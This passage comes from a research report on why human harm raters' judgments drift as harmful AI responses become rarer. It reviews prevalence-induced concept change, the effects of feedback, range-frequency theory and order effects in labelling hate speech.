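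The researchers also chose the proposals in each category whose ratings varied least. Their ambiguous proposals were therefore ones that most people found somewhat acceptable, and the selection probably left out many that some people found fine and others found appalling. Borderline items in harm rating include both types. A change in prevalence may not affect how a rater with a firm view judges a divisive item.

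Whether widening a category is a mistake depends on what the category is for. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Harm guidelines are usually closer to the police example. If a project needs the same standard in June as in January, raters should not reject a response just because they have seen fewer terrible ones lately.

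### Later tests with statements and research proposals

*'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method of Study 7 to another concept with unclear edges. In it, 138 students decided whether each of 240 short statements described part of a mental illness. The statements ranged from being unable to tell what is real to smacking one's lips while eating, with ambiguous cases such as social withdrawal in between. A survey of 1,031 people in Germany had measured how strongly each statement suggested mental illness. For 67 of the students, the share of clear cases of mental illness fell from a third to about 4%, on the same schedule as in Study 7.

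Compared with the stable group, these students became more likely to answer "mental illness," with an odds ratio of 1.66. That would raise a statement's chance of a yes from 50% to about 62%. The evidence is fairly weak. The *p* value was 0.02, and the researchers estimated that their study had only a 65% chance of detecting an effect of this size. They also describe the effects as small. The group that saw fewer clear cases also seems to have started out less willing to call things mental illness. Judging by the published coefficients, about two-thirds of its relative increase only closed that initial gap.

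Age may also matter. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) tested 60 younger and 60 older adults, with average ages of about 22 and 70, on the dots and the research proposals. The older group's judgments shifted less on both tasks, and a model of their choices suggested that this was partly because they tended to repeat their previous answers. Levari was on this team, so the study was not fully independent, but it found the effect on ethical judgments again in a new sample of young adults.

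Confidence may partly explain such differences. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger ran a preregistered experiment in which 81 people told apart two kinds of fictional characters, Boubas and Kikis. For one group, Boubas fell from 50% of the characters to 10%. People who had been more confident in their judgments before the fall were less likely to mistake a Kiki for a Bouba afterward. If this also applies to harm, thorough training might protect raters against drift by making them more sure of the boundary. But the result is a correlation, and people can be confident about a boundary that is in the wrong place.

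Not every attempt to repeat the original work has succeeded. In March 2026, Lukas Roeseler posted on *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a FORRT page that nominates the 2018 paper for replication. Roeseler reported reproducing the Study 1 result from the original data, but said a student under Roeseler's supervision had failed to find the effect with new online participants. The failure is hard to interpret because the post gives no sample size or results, but it matters for harm rating because many raters also work online and unsupervised.

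### The dispute over body size

The most closely examined extension is about women's bodies. In *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women’s Judgments*, Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022) had 419 women aged 18 to 28 judge 800 computer-generated images of women as overweight or not. For about half of the participants, the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94%. In this group, "overweight" judgments of a body with a body mass index of 23.35, which is within the normal range, rose from 11% at the start to 25% at the end. In the group whose share of thin bodies stayed the same, they rose from 8% to 9%.

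The 25% is based on very few judgments. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, an organization that repeats published psychology experiments, found that only 80 of the 42,600 images in the group's last 200 trials showed this body. The experiment put nearly all the ambiguous bodies in the "overweight" half of the range, so they became rare along with the obviously overweight ones. Levari and colleagues avoided this problem with their dots because most of the ambiguous colors were in the purple half, which became more common.

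Clearer Thinking repeated the experiment with 201 women and found no statistically significant effect. The key coefficient was 0.53 (confidence interval −0.38 to 1.43), compared with 3.85 in the original. But the team later realized that it had copied the original study's flaw, and concluded that its result was not strong evidence against the hypothesis.

The two experiments look more alike in the replication report's percentages than in the coefficients. Five of the images, with BMIs from 23.35 to 31.84, fall in the range where people disagree most. Across these five images, women in the original study who had seen more thin bodies chose "overweight" in an average of 42.5% of their late judgments, compared with 35.1% in the stable group. In the replication, the figures were 44.2% and 36.6%, so the gap was about 7.5 percentage points in both studies. This comparison ignores any difference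 between the groups at the start, but it suggests that a modest effect may well be real.

Three of the original researchers defended their finding in a reply, also published by Clearer Thinking (2024). They pooled the two datasets, which included 620 women in total, and found a clearly significant result. This support is weaker than it seems because two-thirds of those women came from the disputed study.

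They also reanalyzed the replication on its own and reported a Bayes factor of 11.7 as strong evidence that the effect was not zero, which seems to be backwards. Their published code computes the evidence that the effect is zero, and a rough calculation from the replication's estimate gives about 11 to 1 in favor of zero. But the calculation assumes beforehand that very large effects are plausible, which makes a small effect look like none, so it doesn't settle whether the effect is zero. A better experiment would show people many more ambiguous bodies.

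Albrecht and Spektor argue in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that the effect of prevalence may depend on social expectations, partly because it was reported to be absent when men's bodies were judged. But according to its title, the 2024 study they cite found that the prevalence of "muscular, but not thin, bodies" biases young men's judgments. Men's boundary therefore seems to have moved for muscularity but not for thinness. Harm also has several dimensions, and a rater could be more susceptible on some than on others.

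Albrecht and Spektor add that nobody has systematically tested what happens when a socially undesirable category becomes rarer. This would be a serious gap for harm rating, but the claim seems overstated, because the 2018 studies made two undesirable categories rarer: threatening faces and unethical proposals.

### From ethics proposals to harm ratings

The experiments resemble harm rating in that people made yes/no judgments about hundreds of items in a row, usually without learning whether they were right. In an interview published in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (Dolan, 2022), Sean Devine, the lead researcher on the body-size study, cautioned that laboratory tasks demand rapid decisions in a short time, whereas real-world body standards change slowly. This caution applies less to harm raters, whose job can consist of making one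 quick decision after another.

A small shift on borderline items could noticeably distort a project's figures. Suppose that at first a third of responses are harmful, a third borderline and a third harmless, and that a rater flags 95%, 40% and 5% of them respectively. The rater flags 47% of responses overall. The developer then improves the model, so that 4% of responses are harmful, 33% borderline and 63% harmless. A rater with an unchanged standard would flag 20%. If the rater now flags 55% of the borderline responses instead of 40%, the total is 25%, and the model's improvement looks smaller than it was. (The rates are invented, although the changed mix is close to the one in Study 7.)

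One important difference is that harm raters usually have written guidelines, while the students had no definition of "blue" or "unethical." A precise rule about weapon instructions leaves little room for the category to widen, but a phrase such as "psychological harm" leaves a lot. So if the effect occurs in harm rating, it should appear mostly in cases that the guidelines leave to judgment. Telling students to be consistent didn't prevent the effect, but this doesn't show that guidelines would fail, because the students still had no rule to follow. That instruction was also tested only with dots, and raters can write down why they flagged a response far more easily than they can remember a shade of purple.

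A language model's response can also be many times longer than the research proposals, which averaged 25 words. Raters reading longer items see fewer of them in an hour, which might weaken the influence of earlier ones. But a long response also contains more to object to, and a rater who has found nothing wrong all morning may look harder. These experiments took place within a single session, so they cannot show whether a widened concept of harm would last until the next day.

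Most of the experiments varied one quality at a time, but harm raters often look for several kinds of harm at once, such as the 14 categories in *BeaverTails*. If a new model stops producing slurs but still gives dangerous medical advice, raters might widen only their concept of hate speech. They might instead become stricter about everything, or not change at all, since the total amount of harm has barely fallen. The experiments don't show which of these would happen.

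The size of the change matters too. Every experiment described here that made a category rarer cut its share to a fifth of the starting level or less. An ordinary model update may reduce harmful responses by much less, and it isn't clear whether a drop from 10% to 8% would have any measurable effect. In projects that collect deliberate attacks, the share of harmful responses may also stay high even as the model improves.

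Finally, professional raters have more practice than students earning course credit, and they may lose work if their labels are inconsistent, which is a stronger incentive than a small chance of $10. The bonus reduced the shift without eliminating it, and the risk of losing work might do the same. But experienced raters could also be more prone to the shift if they stop receiving corrections after training. Albrecht and Spektor note that the effect appears mainly when people get no feedback, and that telling people the right answers can reverse it.

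## Why does the boundary move, and why can feedback reverse it?

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a category widens when its members become rare. People may judge each item by where it stands among all the items they have seen, or only against the last one or two. They may also notice that they are saying "yes" less often and try to make up for it. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the labels alone, but they imply different effects when someone corrects a rater's mistakes. In several experiments, people who learned after every answer whether it was right moved their boundary the other way, putting fewer borderline items in the rare category.

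### An item's place among the others

In 1965, Allen Parducci proposed range–frequency theory, in which a judgment averages two quantities. One is the item's position in the range, meaning how far it lies between the mildest and the most extreme items the person has seen. The other is its rank, meaning roughly the share of items that it exceeds. For a severity scale, this gives

$$J(x) = w\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} + (1 - w)\,F(x)$$

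where *x* is the item's severity, *F*(*x*) is the share of items milder than *x* plus half the share that are equally severe, and *w* is the weight that the person gives to the range.

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 9 in whole steps, all ten levels are equally common, and range and rank count equally. An item at 4 is 4/9 of the way along the range, or 0.44. It is worse than 40% of items and level with 10%, so its rank is 0.45 if ties count as half. The average of the two is about 0.45, so a rater who flags everything above 0.50 passes the item.

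Now suppose the developer improves the model, so that 90% of items are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other 10% evenly from 5 to 9. The item at 4 is still 0.44 of the way along the range, but it is now worse than 72% of items and level with another 18%, which raises its rank to 0.81. The average of these two numbers is 0.63, so the rater flags the item. The average for an item at 3 rises from 0.34 to 0.48, so it only just passes. The rater has become stricter while following the same procedure.

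If this explanation is right, judgments should depend on the range of severity as well as the mix of items. Adding a handful of items at severity 18 would put the item at 4 only 0.22 of the way along the range, and its judgment would fall from 0.63 to 0.52. David Levari, who led the 2018 experiments with dots, faces and research proposals, seems to favor this explanation, judging by the title of his 2022 paper, *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (listed on PhilArchive).

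The range can also shrink. The 2018 experiments still included a few items from the rare category, but a safer model may stop producing the worst responses altogether. If nothing above 6 remained in the example, and the 10% were split between 5 and 6, the item at 4 would be two-thirds of the way along the range and its judgment would rise to 0.74. So a rater's standard might move further when the worst content disappears than when it only becomes rare.

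The theory also predicts that when most items are mild, raters who grade harm on a scale will draw finer distinctions among mild responses and coarser ones among severe responses. In the even mix, the steps from 3 to 4 and from 7 to 8 each change the judgment by 0.11. When most items are mild, the first step changes it by 0.15 and the second by 0.07. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* reports a similar effect when people estimated proportions by eye. Their estimates were higher, relative to the true values, when the proportions they saw were generally lower. When the proportions were bunched near the two extremes, the estimates shifted to spread more evenly over the scale.

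The theory leaves open which items people count. Most raters know of worse things than anything in their queue. If that knowledge sets the top of the range, losing the worst responses from the queue would matter less than the example suggests. A response's rank might still change, since a rater's sense of what is common could come mostly from the job.

### Comparison with the last item

Another explanation doesn't require people to remember the whole distribution. Stewart and Brown (2004), in *Sequence Effects in the Categorization of Tones Varying in Frequency*, had people sort ten tones into two categories and found that the previous two tones affected how people categorized the current one. They proposed that people may have no lasting standard for such judgments and categorize each item only by how it differs from a few recent ones.

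Recent items can shift a judgment in two directions. Hampton (2017), in *Perceptual contrast and response assimilation in sequential categorization without feedback*, separated these effects using familiar categories of animals and faces. People judged an item as less like the one before it (contrast), but they also tended to repeat their previous answer (assimilation). The two effects were independent.

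Contrast would make raters stricter when harmful items become rare. Suppose an item's apparent severity shifts away from the previous item's by a fifth of the gap between them. In the even mix, the previous item has an average severity of 4.5, so an item at 4 seems like a 3.9 on average. In the mostly mild mix, the average is 2.5 and the same item seems like a 4.3. Assimilation has the opposite effect, because raters tend to repeat their previous answer, which was probably "harmless", so the category widens only if contrast is stronger.

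This could explain why the older adults Devine and colleagues tested, who tended to repeat their answers, shifted less than younger ones. The psychologist Robert Wilson argues in a preprint that carry-over accounts for the entire effect in the dots, faces and research proposals. Because carry-over occurs even when the mix of items is stable, Wilson could estimate its strength from people's answers during stable periods and use that estimate to predict how far their boundaries would move when the mix changed.

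It is hard to establish exactly what carries over from one item to the next. As Jones, Love and Maddox (2006) point out, most category-learning experiments always put the same item in the same category. A person who has just seen a severe item has therefore also just been told that it was severe, so the effect of seeing the item can't be separated from the effect of hearing its label.

Carry-over and range–frequency theory may both be right. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* cites work on color in which the last item and the overall range separately affected people's judgments. But the range effects it reviews pull estimates toward the average of the items seen, which would make a borderline response look milder in a mild stream. So people don't always exaggerate differences from what they are used to, and nobody has established which tendency is stronger when people judge harm.

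### Keeping track of one's own answers

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) offer the remaining explanation in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They suggest that people keep a rough count of how often they say "yes." When the count falls, people can't tell whether the items or their own standard changed. If they blame their standard, they try to correct it by saying "yes" to more of the ambiguous items.

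The earlier signal detection example shows how strong this pressure could be. A rater with a *d′* of 2 and a criterion of 1.0 flags 50% of items when half of them are harmful, but only 23% when a tenth are. To return to 50%, the rater would have to lower the criterion to about 0.13 and flag 45% of the harmless items. Even with a smaller shift, the rater would still flag many harmless items.

The explanation fits Ammalainen and Eppinger's finding that people who were more confident in their judgments were less likely to widen the category later. Someone who is sure what counts as harmful will conclude that harmful responses have become rare, whereas someone who is unsure may doubt their own judgment. The explanation fits less well with one result from Levari and colleagues, who told some students in advance that blue dots would become rarer. Those students had a good reason not to worry about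 pressing "blue" less often, but the boundary moved anyway. Lyu and colleagues reply that people often use such information poorly. That may be true, but it makes the explanation harder to refute.

### Does the concept change, or only the answer?

A rater who starts to flag a rude but harmless reply may now see it as worse, or may see it as before but be readier to press "harmful." The yes/no experiments can't easily distinguish the two, because raising every impression of harm by the same amount has the same effect on the labels as lowering the criterion. Either change would appear as a shift in the criterion with no change in *d′*.

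One way around this is to ask a question that doesn't mention the category. Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, first replicated the finding that people's boundary for "blue" depends on how common blue items are. In a separate task, people judged only how similar colors were to one another. The colors came equally from both categories in one condition, while 90% came from a single category in the other. Mühlbauer used the judgments to map the colors in each condition, placing similar colors close together. The distances differed between the two maps, so the mix had changed how similar the colors seemed even though nobody had labeled any of them blue.

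If the same is true of harm, switching from yes/no questions to comparisons would not fully protect a project from drift. Raters who choose the more harmful of two responses don't need a criterion, but they do need to see the difference between the responses, and the mix of items might change how different the responses seem. However, the evidence comes from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes, and judging the similarity of colors is very different from judging medical advice.

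It is hard to choose between the explanations. According to the same abstract, range–frequency theory predicted both the size of the boundary shift and its course over time, but so did criterion-setting theory, a 1984 model in which people continually adjust their criterion.

Why the boundary moves may also depend on the rater's experience. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes an earlier study of people who looked for cancerous blood cells and knew how common they were. Novices and experts shifted their criterion by similar amounts. But in a model fitted to their answers and response times, novices appeared to start each trial leaning toward the more likely answer, while experts appeared to evaluate the image itself differently. Experienced harm raters might therefore find their own shift harder to notice, since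 the responses being rated would look different to them.

### The opposite shift

Long before the experiments with dots, psychologists knew that people who look for rare things tend to miss them. In this low-prevalence effect, the criterion rises, so people need stronger evidence before they report a target. According to Caruso and colleagues, making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%, even when the targets are just as visible. The effect occurs in radiologists and airport security staff as well as in students.

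A leading account holds that people both demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. A harm rater who reads long responses could become more reluctant to flag a doubtful paragraph and also start skimming the last page.

Rare targets therefore seem to make people stricter in one set of experiments and more lenient in another. In many of the search experiments, people received feedback after each trial on whether they were right, but in those with dots, faces and proposals they did not. Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested whether this difference in feedback explained the opposite results.

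The study recruited 60 online workers and analyzed the answers of 51. Each person judged whether dots were blue in two runs of 600 trials, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In both runs, half the dots were blue for the first 200 trials, then the share dropped to 10% without warning. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue once blue dots became rare, as in the original experiments. With feedback, the same people called fewer dots blue at every point on the color scale. Their criterion for answering "blue" moved in opposite directions in the two runs, while their ability to tell the colors apart (*d′*) stayed roughly the same.

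This is also evidence that the widening effect occurs online, despite the reported failure to find it with online participants. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 48 people and shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy, feedback again made people stricter about what belonged to the rare category.

"Blue" has no correct boundary, so the researchers put it at the midpoint of their color scale and marked answers right or wrong accordingly. People therefore learned the researchers' definition from the feedback, as well as how common blue dots were. One sign of this is that people's boundaries were similar to each other's with feedback and scattered without it. But learning a fixed definition should have kept the boundary still, so it can't by itself explain why the boundary moved again when blue dots became rare.

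### Why feedback pushes the other way

Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of mistake people hear about. The rater with a criterion of 1.0 makes about 16 errors in every 100 items. When half of the items are harmful, the rater misses 8 harmful items and flags 8 harmless ones. When a tenth are harmful, the rater misses fewer than 2 and flags about 14 harmless ones. The rater is just as good as before, but almost every correction is now about flagging a harmless item, so the obvious response is to flag less.

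That response even makes sense if the goal is to minimize mistakes. When 10% of items are harmful, a criterion of about 2.1 produces the fewest errors, 7 per 100 items compared with 16 at a criterion of 1.0, but it misses 54% of the harmful items. A criterion of 1.0 is still the best choice if missing a harmful item is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Feedback that only marks answers right or wrong teaches raters to treat both mistakes as equally bad, whatever their importance in the guidelines.

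The exemplar model from earlier in the report predicts the same shift through a different mechanism. A rater who remembers equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, at equal distances from a new item, calls it harmful half the time. If the rater remembers nine times as many harmless cases, the probability drops to 10%. People do shift in this direction when they get feedback, but they shift in the opposite direction without it. Exemplar memory therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in the simple form in which every remembered case counts equally.

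Range–frequency theory explains why the category widens without feedback, but its formula has no term for whether an answer is right or wrong, so feedback could at most cancel the effect, not reverse it. Comparison with recent items doesn't explain the reversal either. The most plausible account combines several processes, in which items look worse when the items around them are mild, and people also adjust their answers based on what they can learn about their own performance.

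When blue dots became rare, feedback sometimes led people to miss even the bluest ones. People given feedback also answered slightly faster, by an average of 31 milliseconds for dots and 57 for shapes. A higher criterion alone would mostly affect ambiguous items, so Lyu and colleagues suspect that people were also deciding too soon. If the same holds for harm raters, regular corrections in a mostly harmless stream could cause them to miss some plainly dangerous responses as well as doubtful ones.

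### Tasks with right answers

The reversal is less clear-cut with medical images than with the dots and shapes used in the laboratory. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people, many of them medical students, used a phone app to sort pictures of skin lesions into cancers and moles. In each block of 80 pictures, either 50% or 20% were cancers, and people either received feedback or didn't. In the blood cell study by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 25 novices and 21 people with relevant professional experience looked for cancerous cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20% partway through each run.

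In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) asked students whether the person in a photograph matched the one on an ID card. Fakes made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the cards, depending on the group. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of the displays.

| Task | With feedback, when targets are rare | Without feedback, when targets are rare |
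|---|---|---|
| Colored dots | Fewer "yes" answers | More "yes" answers |
| Shapes | Fewer | More, unless people had feedback first |
| Skin lesions | Fewer | No reliable change |
| Blood cells, novices | Fewer | No reliable change |
| Blood cells, professionals | Fewer, but a smaller shift | No reliable change |
| ID photos taken at least 6 months apart | Fewer | No reliable change |
| ID photos taken at least a year apart | Fewer | Criterion still shifted |
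| Letter search | More missed targets | Same misses, more false alarms |

The low-prevalence effect appears in every task with feedback. Removing the feedback usually eliminates the effect, but it clearly widens the category only for dots and shapes. For skin lesions, the average criterion fell from 0.34 to 0.31 when cancers were rarer, a change consistent with widening but far too small to distinguish from chance.

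Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that observers may be less ready to move a boundary when they know that each case has a clear right answer. A cell either is or isn't cancerous, whereas people can argue about whether a color is blue. Harm seems to lie between the two, which is another reason to expect any widening mainly in its vaguer categories.

But the experiments differ in other ways. The skin and blood cell studies never reduced targets below 20%, whereas the original experiment with dots went down to 6%, so the drop may have been too small to produce widening. The ID experiments did go down to 10%, but each had only about 85 students across nine conditions, or nine or ten per condition. With groups that small, a modest shift could easily go undetected and a false one could appear by chance, so the difference between the two ID experiments may mean little.

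Experience doesn't seem to prevent the low-prevalence effect. The blood cell professionals shifted less than the novices, but those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood samples a year still shifted when they received feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found the same pattern in people who checked IDs for a living as in people who didn't. Professional harm raters probably can't rely on practice to keep their criterion from shifting either.

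Knowing that targets are rare can also take the place of feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite a study in which people who were told the share of cancerous cells before each block became more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare, even though nobody corrected them. Levari and colleagues' forewarned students instead became more willing to call dots blue. One possible reason is that information about rarity helps only when the answer is a matter of fact. If few cells are cancerous, a doubtful cell probably isn't, but the rarity of blue dots is no evidence about whether a particular purplish dot should be called blue. Telling raters that a new model is much safer could therefore affect those who check facts differently from those who judge insults.

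### What people carry into the next block

Feedback can affect judgments after it stops. In the dot experiment, people who had feedback in their first run called fewer dots blue at the start of the second run than at the start of the first, although half of the dots were blue both times. They still widened the category when blue dots became rare. With shapes, the earlier feedback seems to have prevented the widening altogether.

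In the blood cell study, novices kept a strongly conservative criterion even after cancerous cells became more common. They had just finished a run with feedback, in which cancerous cells had become rare. In the next run, half of the cells were cancerous, but no one told them so. Their average criterion was 0.83 over the first 60 trials and 0.91 over the last 60 before the share of cancerous cells fell again.

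Wolfe's study, designed to measure such effects, compared 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks. People were more reluctant to report cancer after a block with feedback and few cancers, and more willing after one with feedback and many cancers. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The effect of blocks with feedback was as strong in the second half of the following block as in the first, and it remained when more than two hours separated the blocks. Wolfe compares it to education, since people seemed to have learned something lasting about the task.

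These shifts are modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, and people chose how many blocks to do and when. But the shifts are hard to explain by comparison with the last item or two, because the effect of that comparison should have worn off within seconds.

### How large is the effect in visual search?

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each of which measured people's performance when targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) and when they appeared in about half of trials. On average, people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations more conservative when targets were rare (confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The shift in criterion was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies without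 feedback, though this estimate is very uncertain (0.08 to 1.86).

Feedback reversed the direction of the shift with dots, but in visual search it seems mostly to have enlarged a shift that was already conservative. The researchers estimated that nearly all future search studies would find a conservative shift of some size. Letter search in Cox's experiment is a partial exception, since people without feedback made more false alarms when targets were rare.

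The average is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, although Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely cause. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the publications didn't report enough data. The comparison of feedback with no feedback is mostly between different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

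The shift grew by about half a standard deviation for every additional ten percentage points that prevalence dropped. The drops in these studies were all between 25 and 48 points, so it is a stretch to apply this to the smaller changes that a routine model update might bring. Feedback at the end of each block, unlike feedback after each trial, had no detectable effect on the criterion. Block feedback resembles the accuracy summaries that a project might send its raters every week, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

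### Predictions for harm raters

None of these experiments involved harm raters, so what follows is prediction. The table is for a stream of responses that has become mostly harmless. The last column is for a project that secretly adds test items with known answers, most of them harmful, and doesn't tell raters how they did on them.

| Explanation | No feedback | Correction after every item | Hidden test items, mostly harmful |
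|---|---|---|---|
| Place among all items (range–frequency) | More borderline items flagged | At most, the widening stops | Widening partly undone |
| Comparison with recent items | More flagged, if contrast outweighs repetition | At most, the widening stops | Fewer flagged, but only just after a severe test item |
| Keeping track of answers and errors | More flagged | Fewer flagged, and more harm missed | Less widening, because "harmful" answers remain common |

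In the earlier example, suppose test items spread evenly over severities 5 to 9 made up a fifth of the stream. Range–frequency theory predicts that the judgment of the item at severity 4 would fall from 0.63 to 0.55, nearly halfway back to its original 0.45 but still above the boundary.

The explanations' predictions differ more sharply if raters see the correct answers to the test items. Range–frequency theory still predicts less flagging, since the severe items make everything else look mild. Wolfe's results suggest more flagging, because people who received feedback on a set with many cancers became more willing to report cancer afterward. An experiment that gave two groups of raters the same test items, but showed only one group the answers, could help decide between the explanations. The results would also be useful to projects that add harmful test items to keep raters alert, since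 those items could be moving the raters' boundary in either direction.

Most real correction is partial, and what gets corrected may matter as much as how much. A supervisor who reviews only the responses that raters flag will find false alarms but never a missed harmful response, so raters should become more reluctant to flag. If the supervisor instead looks only for missed harm, raters should flag more. Research on visual search offers some support for this. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that exaggerated how many targets people had missed. The participants became more willing to report targets, and in one experiment on breast cancer screening this reversed the usual low-prevalence effect.

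The Burmese hate speech project comes closest to a test with harm raters. Its raters flagged far fewer posts after their first discussion. Hateful posts were probably rare, and when most posts are harmless, correcting raters' errors should sharply reduce flagging. But the discussion may also have clarified the definition, which could explain the whole drop. To separate the two explanations, a project would have to give raters the same definition and the same corrections while varying only the share of hateful posts.

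## How do labels change within one session?

A rater's labels can change over an hour even when the mix of items stays the same and nobody corrects the rater. For harmful text, the best evidence is from Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024). *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* found that raters called fewer tweets hateful or offensive the further they got into a batch of 50. The decline was small, and some of it may have come from differences between the tweets rather than a change in the raters.

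### A decline over fifty tweets

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that produced the labels. The researchers chose 3,000 tweets, many of them borderline. Three people had labeled each tweet for an older project and had disagreed on nearly two-thirds of the sample. The new raters first read definitions of hate speech and offensive language, with examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time.

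Beck and colleagues analyzed the labels of 908 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Each person labeled one batch of 50 tweets, deciding whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Fifteen people labeled each batch, which gave 44,550 answers to each question.

The researchers then fitted a straight line to the share of "yes" answers at each position in the batch. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hateful," from a starting level of roughly 31%, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive," from roughly 59%.

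All 15 raters of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, which makes the cause harder to establish. There were 60 batches, so the same 60 tweets always came last. If they happened to be milder than the 60 that always came first, the labels would differ even if no rater had changed. The researchers randomized the order, so a steady trend toward milder tweets is unlikely, but 60 tweets per position are too few to rule it out. Beck and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that the randomization could have failed.

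The published margins of error don't seem to allow for this. They are the size expected from 44,550 independent answers, but 15 answers about the same tweet are not independent. A rough correction, based on how well different groups of raters agreed, more than doubles the margins. The fall in "offensive" labels would be barely distinguishable from chance, and the fall in "hateful" labels would not be distinguishable from it. The researchers could have compared early and late labels of the same tweet if each rater had seen the tweets in a different order.

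### Screen layout and question order

Kern and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test whether the task's layout affects the labels, so they randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts. The last two columns of the table show Beck and colleagues' estimates of how far the "yes" rate fell, in percentage points, between the first and fiftieth tweets.

| Layout | "Hateful" | "Offensive" | Fall in "hateful" | Fall in "offensive" |
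|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Hate speech for all 50 tweets, then offensive language for all 50 | 33.5% | 54.4% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Offensive language for all 50 tweets, then hate speech for all 50 | 31.8% | 59.0% | 5.8 | 3.2 |

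Layout changed the share of "hateful" labels by up to 6.7 points and the share of "offensive" labels by up to 7.4, more than the average decline over a batch. Raters flagged least when both questions were on one screen, probably the most common layout in practice. Kern and colleagues suggest that some of these raters may have ticked one box and moved on, and that others may have focused on the difference between hateful and merely offensive because the two options were side by side.

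Kern and colleagues use the term "annotation sensitivity" for both this dependence on the method of collection and its effects on trained models. They trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model that researchers often use to classify text, on the labels from each layout. When they tested all five copies on labels from every layout, the one trained on the one-screen labels was the worst at identifying offensive tweets. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the others.

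An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), found a larger effect of question order. Raters called 46.6% of tweets hateful when the question about hate speech came first, and 39.3% when it came second. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the gap, because each person labeled only 20 tweets, according to Eckman, Beck and colleagues' 2022 slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*. The comparable gap in the later experiment was only 1.4 points, so the effect seems to vary a lot between projects.

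The layouts also help to show whether the decline over a batch came from the tweets or the raters. All five groups saw the same tweets in the same positions, so milder late tweets alone should have lowered the labels by similar amounts in every group. But "offensive" labels fell by 6.8 points with one layout and by less than a point with another. This suggests that the raters changed too, although these are the two most different of five noisy estimates.

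### Fatigue and other explanations

Beck and colleagues suspect that fatigue or boredom caused the decline, partly by elimination. The decline didn't vary between layouts in any understandable way, as it should have if particular questions or tweets had influenced the answers that followed. Everyone did the same amount of labeling, however. Survey researchers also know that people take less care toward the end of a long questionnaire and start to settle for good-enough answers.

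Tired raters must have leaned toward "no" (in signal detection terms, their criterion rose), perhaps because it takes effort to notice what is wrong with a tweet. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the decline. A rater who answered at random would say "hateful" half the time, which would raise a rate of 31%. Random answers would lower the rate for "offensive," but about half of the answers at the end of a batch would have to be random to produce the whole drop.

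The two groups that went through all their tweets twice provide some support for fatigue. Raters labeled tweets offensive 59.0% of the time when that question came in the first pass and 54.4% when it came in the second. When the two questions alternated on separate screens, their order made almost no difference to this rate. So the drop seems to come more from having already made 50 judgments than from having answered the other question first.

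Fatigue should also build up during the second pass, but the rate of "offensive" labels hardly fell between its first and last tweets. The rate of "hateful" labels, however, started the second pass at around 35%, about the same as in a first pass, and then fell by almost six points, as though the raters had recovered when the question changed.

Prevalence-induced concept change doesn't predict the decline. The tweets were in random order, so hateful ones should have been about as common at the end of a batch as at the beginning. In the experiments with dots, people's boundary for "blue" stayed the same when the mix of dots did.

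The mix did change, however, when new raters started the experiment. More than half the tweets were offensive, a larger share than most people see in daily life. Range–frequency theory predicts that these raters would become more lenient as they got used to the new mix. A borderline tweet might look worse as the first of the day than after 40 others, many of them plainly hateful.

Habituation could have a similar result. Repetition weakens the rater's reaction to insults, without any comparison between tweets. A rater who is shocked by a slur the first time may barely notice it the tenth time.

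The decline could also be an improvement. Under the raters' instructions, a tweet that uses a hateful term to condemn racism isn't hate speech. A rater who flagged every slur at first and then learned to apply this rule would flag fewer tweets over time. Nobody told the raters whether their answers were right, but they could reread the definitions.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show each rater the tweets in a different order and include tweets that experts had already labeled. They could also give some raters a break halfway through and show others only mild tweets in the first half. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

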